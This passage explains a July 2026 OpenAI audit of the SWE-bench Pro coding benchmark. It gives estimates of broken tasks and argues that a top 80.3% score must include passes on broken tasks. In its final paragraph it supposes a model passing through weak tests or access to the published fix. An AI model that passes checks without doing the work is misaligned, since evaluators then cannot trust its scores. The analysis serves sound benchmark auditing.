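In a July 2026 audit, OpenAI found both kinds of error in SWE-bench Pro. It used an automated filter to pick out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the 731), and software engineers judged 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. A separate audit, described in the online discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the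 tasks were unsolvable. The two estimates are closer than they look, because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

The engineers named weak tests, which can pass incomplete work, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The best pass rate that OpenAI reports for the benchmark is 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. The model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether because the tests were too weak, it guessed the missing details or it had access to the published fix.
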